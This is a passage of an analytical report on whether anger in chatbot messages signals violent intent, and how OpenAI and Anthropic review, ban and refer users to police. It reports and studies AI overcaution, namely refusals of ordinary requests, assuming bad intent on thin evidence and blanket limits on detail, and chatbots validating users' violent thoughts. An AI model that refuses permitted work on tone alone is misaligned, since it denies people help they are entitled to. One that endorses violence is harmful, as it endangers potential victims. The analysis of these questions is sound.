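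A simple experiment would settle the matter. Researchers could take requests that models sometimes refuse and write each one calmly, with anger at the model, and with anger at another person. They could then give each version a harmless purpose, a harmful purpose or no stated purpose, using many different wordings. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on current models. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes how the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against violent extremism online, tested 11 chatbots on users who bring them a grievance. That test is about whether a chatbot might radicalise the user, which is a different question.

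Anger at another person would be the hardest to interpret. "I hate her" expresses an emotion, but it is also evidence of why the writer might want to know where she parks. A model that answered the polite version of the parking message and refused the angry one might be overreacting to tone or making a reasonable guess about purpose. Insults aimed at the model are a better test of whether it reacts to tone alone, because they give almost no evidence of what the user will do with the answer.

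### Anger that follows a refusal

A user's anger can also follow a model's reply. Zeng and colleagues looked at 721,020 cases in which a user replied to a chatbot. The odds that the user's message was hostile or coercive were about twice as high after a refusal as after other replies, and about one and a half times as high after an apology, after adjusting for factors such as conversation length. Hostile messages were still uncommon, following 3.2% of replies with an apology and 1.7% of other replies. In a sample of genuine apologies, more than half offered no fix for what had gone wrong.

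Users who were already abusive or trying to get around the rules would have been refused more often anyway, so this doesn't prove that refusals make people hostile. But when Zeng and colleagues accounted for whether the user's previous message had been hostile, the odds of hostility after a refusal were still 72% higher, so the user's existing mood explains only part of the link. It seems very likely that some harmless people swear at a chatbot because it has just turned them down.

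Hostility also varied by model even before the model had replied. Harassing language appeared in 0.2% of first messages to one model and 7.0% to another. Models with little safety training tended to receive more of it, presumably because people went to them with requests that other models would refuse. A rate of hostile messages that is normal for one product could therefore be alarming for another.

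The other half of *Let Them Down Easy!* suggests that annoyance at a refusal is weak evidence of a person's motives. Zheng and colleagues had 480 people act out harmless and malicious motives and rate the responses they got. The ratings depended far more on the type of response, and whether it matched what people had expected, than on the motive. People rated flat refusals worst. Partial answers, with general information but no actionable detail, cut negative reactions by more than half, which is encouraging for methods like OpenAI's safe completions.

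People assigned a malicious role took a refusal somewhat worse than people assigned a harmless one. This is weak evidence about real attackers, because the participants were acting and the researchers couldn't check how seriously they took the part. Someone who really needed the answer for an attack might be furious at a refusal, or might stay polite and look elsewhere.

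## How far a hostile message raises the probability of harm

A company that receives an angry message has to estimate how likely the writer is to hurt someone. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of harmful intent before anyone reads the message, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. Nobody has measured most of these numbers for chatbot users, so all the inputs in the examples below are illustrative.

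### Anger alone

Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them, or 1 in 100,000, will attack someone within a year. Suppose also that 80% of the attackers and 20% of everyone else sound angry. Then 80 attackers and about 2 million other users sound angry, so the probability that an angry user will attack someone is about 1 in 25,000. This is about four times the probability for all users, because the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. For a calm user, the probability falls to about 1 in 400,000.

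Better sensitivity would hardly help. If all 100 attackers sounded angry, the probability for an angry user would still be only 1 in 20,000.

A likelihood ratio of 4 leads to a much higher probability of harm where violence is common. In *The Risk Screener Violence (RS-V)*, researchers rated prisoners retrospectively and checked who had been violent in prison over four months. Of the prisoners rated a serious concern, 31.8% had been violent, compared with 4.3% of those rated a low concern. About 10% of all the prisoners had been violent, so a "serious concern" rating had a likelihood ratio of roughly 4, the same as anger in the example.

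*A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia* tested a screening tool on patients who had left hospital. The tool used sex, age, previous convictions, and alcohol and drug abuse, which probably reveal more about a person than one angry message does. Only 1% of the patients who screened positive were convicted of violence within a year.

The prior probability of harm also depends on the length of time considered. *Suicide risk assessment* models predictions for patients recently discharged from psychiatric care, and estimates about 77 false alarms per correct prediction over a year but at least 4,600 over a single day. OpenAI also has to predict harm over a short period, because it notifies the police of "imminent and credible" risks. If the 100 attacks in the example were spread evenly across the year, only about one user in 36.5 million would attack on a given day. Some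 signs, such as a question about a shotgun's safety catch, can offset this lower prior by indicating when an attack might happen, but anger rarely indicates the timing.

### Adding a target and a weapon

Suppose the angry user also names a target, with a likelihood ratio of 10, and takes steps to get a weapon, with a ratio of 25. Multiplying all three ratios gives 1,000, which raises the probability from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. Anger contributes least, since the other two signs alone would raise it to about 1 in 400. The ratios of 10 and 25 may both be high, because the Base Rate Study's figures imply upper limits of about 8 for expressing a desire to hurt others and 30 for access to a stockpile of weapons.

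Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs are independent within each group, so that a harmless person who shows one is no more likely than other harmless people to show the next, and often they aren't. A woman whose ex-husband has threatened her may be furious with him, name him and ask how to buy a gun because she wants to protect herself. Her situation explains all three signs, but multiplying the ratios counts each one as separate evidence against her.

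Treating anger, a named target and an attempt to get a weapon as independent signs can greatly overstate the probability of harm. Suppose half of attackers name a target and half try to get a weapon, compared with 5% and 2% of harmless users. If the signs are independent, 20 attackers and about 2,000 harmless users show all three, so a user who shows all three has about a 1 in 100 chance of being an attacker. But if a fifth of the harmless users who try to get a weapon also name a target, and half of those who do both are angry, about 20,000 harmless users show all three signs and the probability falls to about 1 in 1,000.

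Signs can also occur together among attackers, which raises the probability, but this effect is more limited. Only 50 of the 100 attackers try to get a weapon, so the number who show all three signs can rise from 20 to at most 50. The number of harmless people who show all three could rise from 2,000 to as many as 200,000.

Zeng and colleagues used two detectors on chatbot messages, a word list and a moderation classifier, whose signals overlap. Adding the classifier to the word list seems to have provided almost no new information, probably because both detectors react to swearing in erotica and role-play. Of the messages that both flagged, 35% were hostile to the assistant, but about 40% of the word list's flags were already correct, by a slightly different definition. Only about 8% of the messages that the classifier alone flagged were hostile to the assistant.

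Evidence from different conversations can be more useful. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes, called safety summaries, that let the model consider earlier warning signs when a later request looks ordinary. In tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. OpenAI designed those conversations to resemble high-risk situations, so the result doesn't show how often the notes would lead the model to suspect harmless people. Combining evidence across conversations also risks counting the same evidence twice. If a user was furious with his brother last week and still is today, that is closer to one sign than to two.

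### Requests for dangerous capabilities

Anger is probably less common among people who want technical help. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot for dual-use information, and 100 of them intend to misuse it. If 10% of the misusers and 5% of the legitimate users sound angry, anger doubles the probability that a user intends misuse, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. A calm tone lowers that probability by only about 5%, because 90% of misusers and 95% of legitimate users sound calm.

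If the company refused everyone who sounded angry, it would turn away about 50,000 legitimate users to stop 10 misusers, and the other 90 misusers would still get answers. Different assumptions don't make a calm tone much more reassuring. If 30% of misusers sounded angry, a calm tone would lower the odds of misuse by about a quarter. It would halve the odds only if more than half of misusers sounded angry, which seems unlikely for people pretending to be researchers or security consultants.

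### Choosing the comparison group

Anger can be strong evidence of intent to harm among all users yet add nothing among people who make the same request, but it can also be weak evidence among all users and stronger among people who make a particular request. Much of the anger in ordinary chats is about things like broken spreadsheet formulas, so it is weak evidence of violent intent. Most people who ask where a particular person lives want to do something like send a wedding invitation or find a lost relative, and few of them are angry at that person, so anger would be stronger evidence in that group.

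| Comparison group (illustrative) | Probability before anger | Harmful users who sound angry | Harmless users who sound angry | Likelihood ratio | Probability after anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1 in 100,000 | 80% | 20% | 4 | 1 in 25,000 |
| People who ask where someone lives | 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 4% | 20 | 1 in 51 |
| People who ask where an ex-partner lives | 1 in 70 | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 1 in 53 |

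Anger is most informative in the second group. In the third, it adds very little, because most people looking for an ex-partner after a bitter separation are angry whether or not they mean harm. An angry person has nearly the same probability of harm in both groups. In the second group, anger is mainly a clue that the writer is looking for an ex-partner, and a reader of the parking message already knows that.

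A likelihood ratio or a prior taken from one group can mislead when applied to another. Florida schools recorded attempts to carry out about one in nine of the threats they assessed. With a prior that high, a likelihood ratio of 4 would give a probability of about a third, but the prior comes from students whom somebody had already reported, not from chatbot users.

### What researchers have measured

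Zeng and colleagues' patterns for threats against the chatbot matched 0.023% of user messages, and about half of the matches they checked were genuine, which implies roughly one genuine match in every 9,000 messages. The patterns include "shut up" and promises to delete the chatbot, so this figure is almost no help in estimating how often users threaten people.

Some public collections of chats probably understate hostility. *ShareChat* (2025) consists of conversations that users chose to share through public links, and it contains much less toxic content than an earlier collection whose users knew researchers were recording them. People presumably share few of the chats in which they behaved badly.

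The companies have better data but have published little of it. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which would be over 1.35 million people according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a matching figure for violence toward others. It made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

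Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a University of Oxford group that studied frustration and other states in about 250,000 Claude conversations. The early results don't include a rate of anger. Even a published rate would need careful interpretation, because Claude itself classifies the conversations. *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Claude's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", and that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if the question requires one.

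Nobody has published the share of chatbot users who go on to attack someone, or how many of those users sounded angry in their chats. We also don't know the ratios for naming a target and seeking a weapon, or how much the signs overlap. The next table shows how much the answer depends on these unknown figures.

| Prior (illustrative) | Anger, ratio 4 | Anger, ratio 10 | All three signs, ratio 100 | All three signs, ratio 1,000 |
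|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 2 |

The conclusion about anger alone is well supported. If at least 5% of harmless users sound angry, the ratio can't exceed 20, so anger could raise a prior of 1 in 10,000 to only about 1 in 500. The conclusion about all three signs is much less secure, because the probability ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2. The combination deserves attention, but a company can't use these numbers to decide whether it justifies calling the police.

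### How costs set the threshold for action

Whether a probability is high enough to act on depends on what the action costs. Let p be the probability that the user means harm, B the harm that a response would prevent if so, and C the harm that it would do to an innocent user. A response is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose an attack does a million units of harm and each response below would prevent it. The costs are again illustrative.

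| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model asks what the user plans to do | 20 | 1 in 50,000 |
| An employee reads the conversation | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The company closes the account | 2,000 | 1 in 500 |
| The police visit the user | 50,000 | 1 in 21 |

Under these assumptions, anger alone would justify a question but not a human review, because the probability of harm is only 1 in 25,000. All three signs together would justify closing the account if the probability were 1 in 100, but only a review if overlap between the signs reduced it to 1 in 1,000.

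A response that rarely works needs stronger evidence to justify it. OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account, but she opened another. If closing an account prevented only one attack in 20, B would fall to 50,000 and the threshold would rise to 1 in 26, almost as high as for a police visit.

False alarms also take up reviewers' time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. If such a group had to read every angry conversation, it would take longer to reach the few that describe a plan.

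According to *Risk assessment tools in criminal justice and forensic psychiatry*, more than half of the people whom formal violence risk tools rate as high risk typically don't go on to offend, while about 9% of those rated as low risk do. These missed cases often cause public outrage. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* describes how the rarity of violence leads services to restrict many patients who would never have been violent. AI companies have a similar incentive to be too cautious, because missed attackers are more likely to make the news than wrongly banned users.

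### When users learn that anger counts against them

These calculations assume that people don't change how they write. Once attackers know that angry messages lead to refusals or reviews, they can leave out the insults. Harmless users may meanwhile get angrier, since the Oxford group's early results suggest that people tend to push back when Claude refuses or disagrees. If the share of attackers who sound angry falls from 80% to 30%, and the share of harmless users who do rises from 20% to 25%, the likelihood ratio for anger falls from 4 to 1.2.

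The change in how much a calm tone lowers the odds of an attack is more dangerous, because a company that still relied on calm as much as before would trust calm users far too much. In the original example, a calm tone cut the odds by three-quarters. Now it cuts them by only about 7%, because 70 of the 100 attackers sound calm, up from 20.

If careful planners avoided writing angrily, a detector that flags hostile messages could miss them and still seem to work as well as before. Impulsive or careless people would continue to write angrily, and reviewers would continue to find that some of them were dangerous. The planners' conversations would not be flagged, so the mistake might go unnoticed.

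Requests are harder to disguise than tone, because someone who needs an address has to ask for it somewhere. That person can still invent a harmless reason, split the task between accounts or use a search engine. Some frightened or furious people who would never hurt anyone may stop confiding in the chatbot, and a few people who would have revealed a real plan may stop too.

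## What companies do when a user sounds dangerous

### From a flag to a decision

At OpenAI, software usually flags a worrying conversation before anyone reads it. OpenAI says in its April 2026 statement on safety that it uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files. A trained employee then reads what the software has flagged and decides whether to dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on for closer review.

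When OpenAI finds a serious breach, it tries to ban the user immediately, along with any other accounts the person has. The user can appeal. Most bans for violence involve only the company and the user. Staff investigate a few cases further and rate the overall risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts on the difficult ones. If staff conclude that the risk to other people is imminent and credible, OpenAI tells the police.

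OpenAI doesn't specify the structured criteria in its statement, so anger may be a factor in them. The statement mentions anger only in a list of things people may bring to ChatGPT, alongside fear and questions about the news.

The software finds only what the company has set it to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or distress. That gap could also lead a company to miss violent users, because several who showed no obvious anger did show suicidal signs in their chats.

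A more sensitive detector would catch more of these users but also give reviewers more to read. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, O'Leary promised the Canadian government that OpenAI would periodically reassess its automated systems' thresholds. The small review team is already overwhelmed. One former member, Sarah, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living, according to Pulitzer Center. OpenAI's statement omits the number of reviewers and the time they spend on each case, so we can't tell how careful a typical review is.

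### The threshold for calling the police

When OpenAI's reviewers banned the future Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025, their test for telling the police was "credible and imminent planning". The company had changed that test by February 2026. O'Leary wrote that a user might now qualify for a referral without discussing a target, means or time, and that OpenAI would refer the attacker's account if it discovered the account today.

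Both versions of the test contain the words "credible" and "imminent". The main difference is that reviewers used to look for planning and now look for risk, which they can infer from a pattern of messages that never mentions a plan. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so if OpenAI would now call that risk imminent, either it is using the word loosely or hindsight has made the old messages look more urgent than they would to a reviewer today who didn't know about the attack. Hindsight is a possible explanation because O'Leary was writing 16 days after the shooting.

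O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which probably means before the attack. If so, OpenAI either hadn't finished the revision in time or hadn't rechecked this account against the new criteria. Rechecking old bans would be an easy improvement, since reviewers have already read those conversations.

OpenAI made about 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly one for every four million ChatGPT users. The company is clearly not reporting everyone who sounds angry, or even most people who mention killing someone. But the count doesn't show how often the referrals were right. According to Rijo, OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and cited two news stories. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer whom the authorities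 accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers.

The farmer left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so the police must have arrested him around 20 June, too early for his case to be one of the third-quarter referrals. His lawyer says he is innocent and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the omission is serious, because chatbots sometimes encouraged violent ideas in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied. An investigator who saw only the user's messages could not tell whether that had happened.

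OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo points out that the company hasn't promised any particular figures. The most useful figures would be how many of the people it referred turned out to be dangerous, and how many people hurt someone after it considered referring them but didn't. OpenAI would need help from the police to compile both.

#### Anthropic

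Much less is known about how Anthropic decides. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, looked for a description of the process and found policies that cover what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or by what threshold. The public has to infer the threshold from two cases about six weeks apart.

In the first case, a Claude user wrote on a Friday in August 2026 that he had bought an AR-15 rifle, and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him, and at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday it told the San Francisco police. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September the police had neither arrested nor charged him. The second case was the woman in Florida who told Claude about shooting up a sheriff's office. According to Brinsa, she wrote the next night that she had got a new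 gun.

Both users named a target and claimed to have a weapon, so Anthropic could have reported them under almost any sensible rule. The cases don't show what Anthropic does when a user is furious but vague. The delay of three and a half days in the first case is long if someone with a rifle means what he says, but it is hard to judge because Brinsa doesn't report when an employee first read the message. A spokesperson for Anthropic said the process had worked as intended.

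### How the criteria compare with threat assessment

Threat assessors also ask about targets, means and planning, but they treat each answer as one piece of evidence. A checklist that requires all three would miss people like John Salvi, who praised a murderer and made no recorded threat before he attacked two clinics. OpenAI's newer criteria are closer to what Fein and Vossekuil recommended in the 1990s, because they cover people who pose a threat but haven't threatened anyone. The newer criteria will presumably also produce more false alarms.

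Clinicians use a similar method with suicidal patients. One described it in *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian et al., 2026), an interview study about chatbots that refuse to discuss sensitive subjects. The clinician asks whether the patient has a plan, then whether they have the means to carry it out, then whether they have tried before. Each yes raises the level of concern. The clinician may also ask patients to rate their intent from one (no intention) to five (in the middle of an attempt), with higher ratings calling for stronger responses.

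OpenAI is adding more steps of this kind between doing nothing and calling the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises the changes the company announced on 30 October. When a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more careful with information that the user could misuse. It will also be able to end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence or on badly hurting someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if that happens repeatedly. The company said it would start introducing these changes within a few weeks.

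Fixation had the lowest likelihood ratio of the six warning behaviours in Almond and colleagues' survey of people who had made threats, so a mild response suits it. Fixation would be a reasonable reason to stop discussing rifles with someone, but a poor reason to send the police to their home. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI hasn't defined "warning signs", so outsiders can't check whether an angry rant about a landlord would count as one.

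Looking at recent chats also lets the system detect changes over time. Assessors want to know what an angry person is angry about, whether he calms down and whether he has started acting on it. In the Virginia guidelines, a student's anger can make a threat less worrying if the anger passes and the student has no plan. Anger is a reason to read the surrounding messages, and a reviewer who finds only complaints about a spreadsheet can end the review.

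Unlike a threat-assessment team, a reviewer can't interview anyone. OpenAI's reviewers had no obvious way, other than contacting the police, to learn that officers had once removed guns from the Tumbler Ridge attacker's home.

### What the rules for models say about stated intent

The companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude has an example similar to the parking message. Claude should help someone who asks how to reset the password for an online bank account, but not someone who asks how to reset their grandmother's password in order to steal her money. The constitution also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best across the whole group. This is a practical way to handle identical messages sent with different intentions. The constitution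 lists assuming bad intent on thin evidence among the faults of an overcautious model.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should generally assume in ambiguous cases that the user means well, but it should refuse someone who reveals an intention to hurt people, even if it would normally answer the question. Under OpenAI's rules on violence, ChatGPT may discuss the subject for historical or educational reasons but should leave out operational detail that could help someone commit it.

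Under both sets of rules, "I hate her and I hope she rots" is not a statement of intent, so a model can write the angry letter. The parking message is harder because the writer explains why they dislike their ex-partner but not why they need to know where she parks. The rules leave that case to the model's judgement.

Some of OpenAI's October changes don't depend on the user's intent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct past attacks, describe how the attackers got their weapons, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. These limits apply to everyone, whatever their age or reason for asking. People can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to spot warning signs. Teenagers will also lose access to practical information about weapons and security systems, even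 if nothing suggests that they are violent.

A rule like this makes sense when a dangerous user asks calm questions. The Tumbler Ridge attacker asked what time of day earlier shootings had happened, which would not by itself have triggered a rule about stated intent. But historians, journalists and crime writers will also get less detail, however well they explain why they are asking. Constantin notes that the limits apply even to details available elsewhere online, so a determined attacker can still find those details, though perhaps with more effort.

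### Ways of replying to an angry user

A model can usually do more than answer or refuse. It can ignore the anger, ask about it, acknowledge it, leave out part of the answer, suggest that the user get help, or end the conversation.

The best reply to the spreadsheet message is to fix the formula. The letter message also deserves an ordinary answer, though a model might suggest waiting a day before sending the letter. One refusal that Tang and colleagues discussed with clinicians involved a user who was angry about an online conflict and had asked ChatGPT for an angry letter. One clinician said that someone a stranger could upset that much might be just as easily influenced by a computer. That seems a good reason for the model to stay calm while it helps, but a weak reason to refuse.

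The model should answer the parking message with a question, such as "What do you need to do there?" Users in the same study said they would much rather explain themselves than have a chatbot guess. A clinician said that if someone asked where to buy methamphetamine, they would ask what the person hoped to get from it, because a landlord might have offered to accept the drug instead of rent. A dangerous user can lie, so the model should give little weight to a reassuring answer. But many people will say what they need, and the model can often help with that without giving the risky information. If the writer has court papers to deliver, a professional process server can do it, and the writer doesn't have to learn where the ex-partner parks.

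A model can acknowledge a user's anger in one sentence, but it must not endorse revenge. It can safely say "It sounds as though she hurt you badly", but not "she deserves whatever she gets". Moore and colleagues found that chatbots validated the feelings of users with violent thoughts far more often than they discouraged the violence, so models need to discourage violence as well as acknowledge feelings.

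#### How refusals sound

When a model withholds something, its wording may affect what happens next. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and used GPT-5.5 to classify the replies. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, such as that the request was harmful or illegal, only 6% cited the company's rules, and about 23% gave no reason. Among Claude Opus 4.6's refusals, 92% gave an ethical reason.

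OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those released in early 2026 did so in at most 4%. Models offered to help with something else in 55% of refusals and gave a safer alternative in 39%.

Li and colleagues worry that moral criticism shames or provokes people, but they didn't test this on users, and most of their requests were bad enough that a moral objection was reasonable. The loss of apologies may not matter much either, since Zeng and colleagues found that users were more hostile after an apology than after other replies, probably in part because chatbots apologise when they have made a mistake. The criticism is more worrying when the user is likely to be in distress, and about 40% of refusals to requests about suicide and self-harm still condemned the request. An angry person who asks an ambiguous question probably deserves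 at least as much restraint as someone in distress, because the model could easily be wrong about them.

Tang and colleagues provide some evidence of how refusals feel. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 clinicians, then interviewed 16 of them. One user felt "kind of betrayed" when a chatbot refused to help during an online conflict. Another felt angry and sad, as if losing a friend, but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to recommend getting help. On average, users rated refusals 3.6 and clinicians rated them 4.1, both near the middle of a scale from one (extremely harmful) to seven (extremely helpful). Both groups expected the long-term effects to be better than the immediate ones.

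These numbers warrant caution because only 13 of the users had been refused themselves, and many of the examples they rated came from complaints in the news or on Reddit. The study is good evidence that a refusal can make a vulnerable person angry, which is another reason not to read much into anger that follows one. It can't show how someone planning an attack would react to a refusal.

#### Suggesting help and ending the chat

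The standard reply to distress is to refer the user to a crisis line, but users often found this dismissive. One felt "infantilized" when told to see a doctor. Another avoided 988, the American crisis line, because a call could lead to a police welfare check. A suggestion that fits the person's situation would probably work better, such as a domestic violence service for someone afraid they might hurt their partner.

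Li and colleagues also object to some offers of help, which they think treat the user as sick and may provoke them. For example, when a user asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and suggested seeing a mental health professional in case the user was thinking of harming others. That suggestion seems reasonable because the user had asked how to injure a person, but it would be insulting in reply to the spreadsheet message.

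Ending the chat is the most drastic thing a model can do by itself, and companies differ on when to allow it. OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT do it when someone is fixating on harming another person. When Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations in August 2025, it told them not to do so if the user might be about to hurt themselves or someone else. Anthropic's rule lets a frightened or furious person keep talking when talking might help, while OpenAI's could stop a long conversation in which the model has begun to go along with a violent fantasy.

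There isn't much evidence for either continuing the conversation or ending it. A model should probably keep responding only if it still reliably discourages violence late in a long conversation. One of the users Tang and colleagues interviewed suggested a compromise, a "listening mode" in which the person can keep writing but the chatbot no longer answers in its usual voice.

### The dispute over earlier referral

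The families suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge have the most obvious argument for calling the police sooner. The company had read the attacker's messages months before the attack and was worried enough to ban her, and some of its staff reportedly wanted to report her. The Canadian ministers who met OpenAI in February asked for a direct line between the company and the country's police, which O'Leary agreed to set up.

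The argument for a referral to the police is stronger than the messages alone would make it. A company doesn't need to be sure that a user is dangerous for a referral to be useful, because the police may know something the company doesn't, such as an earlier call to the house or a registered gun. A ban doesn't connect the messages with what the police know, and in this case it didn't even keep the user off ChatGPT.

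Opponents of earlier referral can argue that mistaken referrals harm people. Armed officers may come to the home of someone who was joking or writing fiction, and a person in a mental health crisis may get hurt. The Brazilian farmer was detained for 54 days on an accusation that he denies. Police visits are also likely to affect some groups more than others, since classifiers have tended to rate African American English as more toxic than other English.

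People may also stop confiding in chatbots. One user interviewed by Tang and colleagues said that an unexpected refusal made a safe conversation feel like surveillance, because it was no longer clear what the company would do with the information. If people stop mentioning violent thoughts, the police can't find out about them and the chatbot can't try to talk them out of acting. Nobody seems to have measured this effect. The woman in Florida apparently didn't know that anyone could read her chats, which suggests that many users haven't yet adjusted what they write, though they may as more arrests make the news.

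#### The comparison with therapists

In July 2025, a month after OpenAI banned the future attacker, its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that conversations with AI should have the same kind of privacy as conversations with a therapist, as Smith (2025) reported. But a therapist's confidentiality has limits. In 1969, a patient at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist that he intended to kill a woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the patient killed her two months later. In 1976, the Supreme Court of California ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim. Many other American states have since adopted some version of this duty.

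The comparison with therapists supports referral when a user names a victim and seems to mean it. It doesn't support reporting people for being angry, since therapists hear angry patients every day. Therapists also know their patients and can ask questions before they decide, whereas a company with hundreds of millions of users usually has only the text.

A clinician told Tang and colleagues that she explains to all her patients at the outset when she would have to break confidentiality. AI companies could easily do the same with a short notice in the chat window. The notice would lead some careful attackers to hide their intentions, but they already have good reason to do that, and it would be fairer to everyone else.

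#### Legal duties and other people to tell

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act allows but doesn't require providers to give the authorities a user's messages if they believe in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. This may be one reason companies put so much weight on imminence, since a vague worry about someone's state of mind is hard to describe as an emergency. American law does require providers to report child sexual abuse material when they find it.

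The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further on violence by requiring a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting. Such a duty would make referrals more consistent between companies, but could also lead them to report weak cases to protect themselves, especially if the law punished missed reports but not mistaken ones.

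A company could also alert someone other than the police, such as a relative. When OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account for violence, it already alerts parents who have linked their account to the teenager's. In April, OpenAI said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact for the company to notify if they might need support. A relative may know whether the person always talks like this, and hearing from a relative is much less frightening than a visit from the police. But the relative may be the person at risk. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed her mother and brother before she went to the school, so a company that plans to alert a family member should first check whom the user is angry with.
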